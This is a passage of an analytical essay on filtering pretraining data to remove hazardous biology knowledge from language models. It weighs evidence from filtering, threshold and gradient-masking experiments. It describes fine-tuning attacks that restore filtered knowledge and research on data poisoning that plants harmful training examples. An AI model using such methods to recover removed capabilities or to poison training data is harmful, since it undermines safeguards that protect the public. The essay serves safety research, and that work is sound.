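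Llama would repeat the mistakes it made on the seeds, so the labels should come from another source. An expert who spent half an hour on each of the 2,000 documents in the table would need about 1,000 hours, or six months. A second language model would be much faster, and a person could check a sample of its labels.

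## The argument that rough seeds are good enough

Balancing the sources, styles and subjects of a seed set takes a lot of work, and labelling a sample of the target corpus can take an expert months. O'Brien and colleagues did little of either. A model's writing style predicted the label in their seed set, hardly any of their negatives were ordinary virology papers, and they describe no check of how hazardous most of their positives were. Their filter still worked well by the measures they used, so a builder could reasonably ask whether better seeds are worth the work.

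The strongest case for rough seeds has four premises:

1. Most hazardous knowledge sits in documents that resemble the seeds, because both are mainly technical writing.
2. Removing harmless text by mistake costs little, because there is plenty more of it.
3. A low threshold makes up for poor seeds, because it catches hazardous documents that the classifier scores too low.
4. What slips through is too little for a language model to learn from.

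The premises depend on one another. A low threshold removes more harmless text, which is acceptable only if losing it does little harm. No threshold catches all hazardous text, so the argument also depends on the model learning almost nothing from what gets through.

### What the biology filter achieved

O'Brien and colleagues compared a model trained on unfiltered text with models trained on filtered text. Their "strong filter" uses the keyword list alone and removes every document the list flags. Their "weak filter" does the same to the main corpus, but in the scientific mixture it restores flagged documents that the classifier scores below 0.0105. At that threshold the filter removed about 5% of the mixture. The team does not say whether it was aiming for 5%. It tuned the classifier very little because it was wary of overfitting.

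| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of main corpus removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Share of scientific mixture removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP biology exam, all 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| The 868 questions that are harder to guess | 43% | about 35% | 34% |
| 1,076 questions, without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

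Guessing scores 25% on each version of the exam. On the full exam, both filtered models kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. That result may understate the effect of filtering, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In the hardest version, the team never shows the model the options together and instead checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models fell to about chance only on this version, possibly because much of their remaining advantage was skill at multiple-choice tests.

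The general tests cover broad academic knowledge, physical common sense and the ability to continue a passage. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities, although the strong filter lowered the average score by half a point. The weak filter raised it by nearly two points, mostly because of one test in which the model predicts a passage's last word. Differences of this size are probably chance variation between training runs.

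The strong filter never uses the classifier, so the seeds affect its results only through the keywords. A model whose training data all went through both stages is a better test of the classifier. That model averaged 30.5% over the two harder versions of the exam, only 0.6 points more than the strong filter's model. This suggests that a classifier trained on lopsided seeds could return documents to the training data while barely raising the model's score on these versions.

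### Premise 1: hazardous knowledge resembles the seeds

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. A tendency to be abusive, or to go along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge. They attacked another group's small models, which had been trained on text without toxic and harmful content, and found that the filtering gave little protection. If dangerous biology appears mostly in papers and in texts that draw on them, papers are sensible seeds.

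The exam is poor evidence for this premise because it shares sources with the seeds. The forget corpus includes papers that Li and colleagues used in writing the questions. The corpus also supplied the keywords, about 90% of the classifier's positives (counting the rewritten papers), and many of the labels the team used to tune Llama's instructions for judging web pages. A low score therefore shows that the filter removed text like the forget papers, but it is much weaker evidence that the filter removed other kinds of hazardous text.

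Two of the team's other tests have the same weakness. The team fine-tuned its models on the forget corpus to see how quickly an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. It also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from abstracts in that corpus to see whether the models could use a passage in the prompt.

An invented example shows how badly a shared origin for seeds and exam questions could mislead. Suppose half the hazardous knowledge in a corpus is in journal papers and half in forum posts, but 95 of an exam's 100 questions come from papers. A model trained on the whole corpus answers 60% of each kind correctly. A filter then removes all the papers and none of the posts. A model trained on what remains guesses on the 95 questions from papers and still gets 60% of the other five right. It scores about 27%, close to chance, but still has half of the hazardous knowledge.

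Defenders of the filter have several replies. The forget corpus has about 19 papers for every biology question, so it must contain many that no question-writer used. The question-writers also drew on public online information about past attacks. The filter ran mostly on web pages, and a fact from a virology paper may appear on hundreds of them, so the score would hardly have fallen if the filter had recognised only the paper.

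These replies show that the filter could recognize a fact from a paper in other texts, but not that it could find hazardous facts that the forget papers never mention. Exam scores broken down by topic would help, because questions about past attacks draw less on PubMed than questions about virology do. A stricter test would leave the source papers for half the questions out of the seeds and check whether scores on that half fell as far as on the other half. Outsiders cannot run this test because Li and colleagues have not published which papers go with which questions.

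Rathi and Radford avoid part of the problem because they did not draw their seeds from the documents behind an exam. Besides multiple-choice questions, they asked their largest models health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers from models trained with token filtering to be about 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's (a caption in the paper gives up to 20 times). Filtering whole documents, as the biology filter does, had a smaller effect.

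However, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous text, which is a poor match because medicine is a common subject with a distinctive vocabulary, while someone describing a way round a safety check may use no technical terms. Success on medicine shows that filters can remove a subject that a classifier recognises well, but recognising hazardous text is the harder part of the problem.

### Premise 2: mistaken removals cost little

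The general tests support this premise. The team trained every model on 550 billion tokens, going through a filtered corpus slightly more than once to make up the difference. Losing 8% of a web corpus matters little because the model trains on other web pages instead.

*Beyond Data Filtering* found the same effect in a small model, with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. A narrow filter removed only biology articles, and a broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and the environment. An unfiltered model would have needed 10% more compute to predict text on culture, geography and history as well as the narrowly filtered model did, and 15% more to match the broadly filtered one, because the filtered models spent more of their training on those subjects.

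Performance was much worse on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, where the model trained with the broad filter only matched an unfiltered model trained with a third of the compute. The narrow filter caused a 7% loss, because learning biology also helps with medicine. The broad filter was designed to discard these subjects, but a hazard classifier that had learned a strong topic cue would have a similar effect even if its designers didn't intend it.

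A broad exam can hide this kind of damage, because a model's average score across history, law, physics and biology barely changes when it loses immunology. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology separately, but only at high-school and college level and without virology or medical genetics. The people most likely to notice a loss, such as vaccine researchers, work in the subjects those tests excluded. Rathi and Radford measured the effect on biology as a neighbouring subject and found that token filtering slightly lowered their models' scores, with no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

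The 8.42% is also a share of documents. A long document has more chances to contain two keywords, so the filter probably removed more than 8.42% of the text.

One reply is that some of this loss is intended, because Li and colleagues wanted models to lose expert-level virology. Another is that a developer can give the knowledge back to trusted users. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of sensitive biology that only those users can access. That could work for a model that stays on the company's servers. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot choose who gets the database, and a researcher who downloads the model has to supply the missing papers.

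### Premise 3: a low threshold makes up for poor seeds

Lowering the threshold corrects one kind of fault in a seed set, too many negatives, because that fault doesn't change how the classifier ranks documents.

Poor seeds can also make the classifier rank documents badly. Suppose the positives include no forum posts, and the classifier cannot tell hazardous posts from harmless ones. Lowering the threshold until the filter removes a tenth of the harmless posts would then remove about a tenth of the hazardous ones, which is no better than deleting posts at random. If the classifier has also learned to associate informal writing with harmlessness, it will score hazardous posts below harmless papers, and the filter will have to remove most of those papers before it removes the posts.

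In a two-stage filter, the classifier's threshold affects only the documents that the keyword list flagged. A document with fewer than two keywords stays in the corpus at any threshold. At a threshold of zero, the classifier removes everything the list flagged, which turns the weak filter into the strong one. In the scientific mixture, that meant removing another 3.9 million documents. The score on the full exam fell by only 1.25 points, and the score on the harder-to-guess questions did not fall.

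The reverse comparison would show how much the low threshold contributed. O'Brien and colleagues released a model whose filter used a threshold of 0.5, but did not include it among the 11 models in their main tests.

Rathi and Radford carried out the most direct experiments on filtering with imperfect labels. In one of them, they simulated a worse classifier by flipping the decisions of their best one at random. If a classifier agrees with the reference labels at a rate *a*, and each decision flips with probability *r*, its error rate becomes

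1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

The classifier agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time, so flipping 5% of its decisions raises the error rate from 11% to 14.9%. For each rate of flipping, the researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text and measured the compute slowdown. A slowdown of 100 means that the filtered model is as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute. The slowdown followed a power law, shrinking sharply when a low error rate rose slightly and levelling off as errors mounted.

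This result weakens the case for rough seeds, since it suggests that the last few points of accuracy matter most. Poor seeds cause systematic errors, which could do more harm than the same number of random flips, though the experiment did not compare the two. Random flips are equally likely in a textbook and a forum post, so some text of every kind still gets the right label. But a classifier trained only on papers might miss nearly every forum post, and a model could then learn whatever appears mainly in forum posts.

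To find out whether a low threshold can compensate for errors, the two researchers also varied the share of tokens that the filter removed. Removing more tokens brought the models closer to the ideal of ignorance about medicine and competence in other subjects, provided the models were large enough. The researchers explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and most of the rest, but a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. Aggressive filtering also made the models worse in all subjects.

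The paper concludes that even bad classifiers can make good filters. But the experiment used the paper's best classifier, set to a lower threshold. Low thresholds were not tested on the version with flipped decisions, or on a classifier trained on worse seeds. The experiment shows that a good ranking still works at a low threshold, but a builder with poor seeds may not have a good ranking.

### Whether a classifier can outgrow its labels

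A subtler defence of rough seeds is that the classifier may be more accurate than the labels it learns from. As explained earlier, this can happen when labelling mistakes are random, because they partly cancel out over many examples.

Rathi and Radford tested this with a weak teacher. They trained a linear probe on a 13-million-parameter network, using up to half of their seed documents. This weak classifier labelled the other half, and a probe on their 224-million-parameter network learned from those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than its teacher when both scored tokens, but consistently less accurate when both scored whole documents.

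They do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that each document gives a document classifier one label but a token classifier hundreds, so the token classifier has many more chances to find the pattern behind imperfect labels.

Token classifiers also worked with coarse labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token inherited the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Language models trained on text filtered by these classifiers were also only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size. A builder who can only afford document labels might therefore do better to train a token classifier on them.

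The classifier in the biology filter learned from document labels and judges long passages, so the less encouraging result is the relevant one, though it isn't an exact match. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier learned partly from Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model, and they fine-tuned the whole network instead of training a probe. Their labels are also weak for a different reason, since they record where a paper came from. In the experiment, the weak teacher learned from the same mixture of sources as its student, so it doesn't show whether either kind of classifier can overcome seeds that leave out a whole type of document.

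### Premise 4: what slips through is too little to learn from

The fine-tuning attacks are the best evidence for this premise. If training has only suppressed some knowledge, a little fine-tuning usually brings it back, so a model that relearns slowly probably never had it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the forget corpus. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

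Filtering also became more effective as Rathi and Radford trained larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for the best token filter. If larger models learned better from the medical text that filters miss, the slowdown should have shrunk with size.

Some evidence counts against this argument. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up basic French from English training documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. A classifier that judges whole documents would probably have labeled most of those pages as English. Hazardous knowledge could survive filtering in the same way, as a paragraph in a long page about something else.

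*Beyond Data Filtering* measured the effect of filter leaks in a controlled setting. The researchers tried to keep a 64-million-parameter model from learning Spanish by removing the Spanish stories from a training set of short stories in English and Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model's Spanish improved quickly. Missing 1% left in about 7 million tokens.

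The filter in the running case could miss a similar amount of text. If 1 in 1,000 of the 550 billion training tokens were hazardous, as assumed earlier for illustration, and the filter missed 1% of them, 5.5 million hazardous tokens would remain. The comparison is loose, because Spanish grammar recurs in every sentence while a particular laboratory fact may appear only a few times. Still, a few clear statements of a dangerous fact may be enough for a model to learn it.

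It is also unclear whether the trend towards better filtering continues in larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, in which the number of examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for filtered data, a filter that misses a fixed percentage of harmful text would become less safe as the corpus grows. This evidence is indirect, because planting a behaviour on purpose is different from a model learning a fact by accident. Rathi and Radford themselves warn that very capable models might learn dangerous skills from a few missed samples.

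The biology filter's models are a mild test in this respect. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the exam, and it finished at 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 72.4%, probably because it was trained on far more text. A filtered model trained for that long would probably also be exposed to far more of the documents that the filter had missed.

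### Training methods that tolerate missed documents

Another way to handle imperfect labels is to change how the model learns from documents the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes selective gradient masking, which keeps all the text but confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, along with 64 of 4,096 other units, for this knowledge.

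During training, documents labelled as biology change only the reserved parameters. The developer switches those parameters off for a sample of documents labelled as something else, so the model learns to work without them. All remaining documents, which may include some unlabelled biology, train the whole network in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

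The method tolerates mistakes because unlabelled documents on the unwanted subject also tend to change the reserved parameters, which have already specialised in it. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had a lasting effect. If a filter had missed the same text, all of it would have affected the model. The leakage was also smaller in larger models, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

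On Wikipedia, masking removed more biology than either of the simple filters, though they did nearly as well. An unfiltered model would have needed about 1% of the compute to match the masked model on biology, and 4% or 5% to match the filtered models. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, the masked model lost 38%, compared with 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the broad one. Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

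These results partly support the argument for rough seeds. The labels came from an automatic topic classifier that gave each article a single category, so plenty of biology must have remained in articles about other things, yet even the narrow filter left the model with very little ability in biology. But the researchers measured this ability by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, and they acknowledge that the models were too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. They also acknowledge that biology made up about 4% of the tokens, probably far more than hazardous text does in a real corpus.

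Masking still requires carefully chosen seeds. A harmless article wrongly labelled as biology changes only the reserved parameters, so deleting those parameters also deletes what the model learned from it, much as a filter would have removed the article. The method's tolerance for missed documents may also depend on how closely they resemble the labelled ones. In the Spanish experiment, the unlabelled stories were of the same kind as the labelled ones, and in the Wikipedia experiment, all the text came from one encyclopedia. A harder test would label only journal papers as biology, leave forum posts on the same subjects unlabelled, and measure how much of the posts' content the model retained after the deletion.
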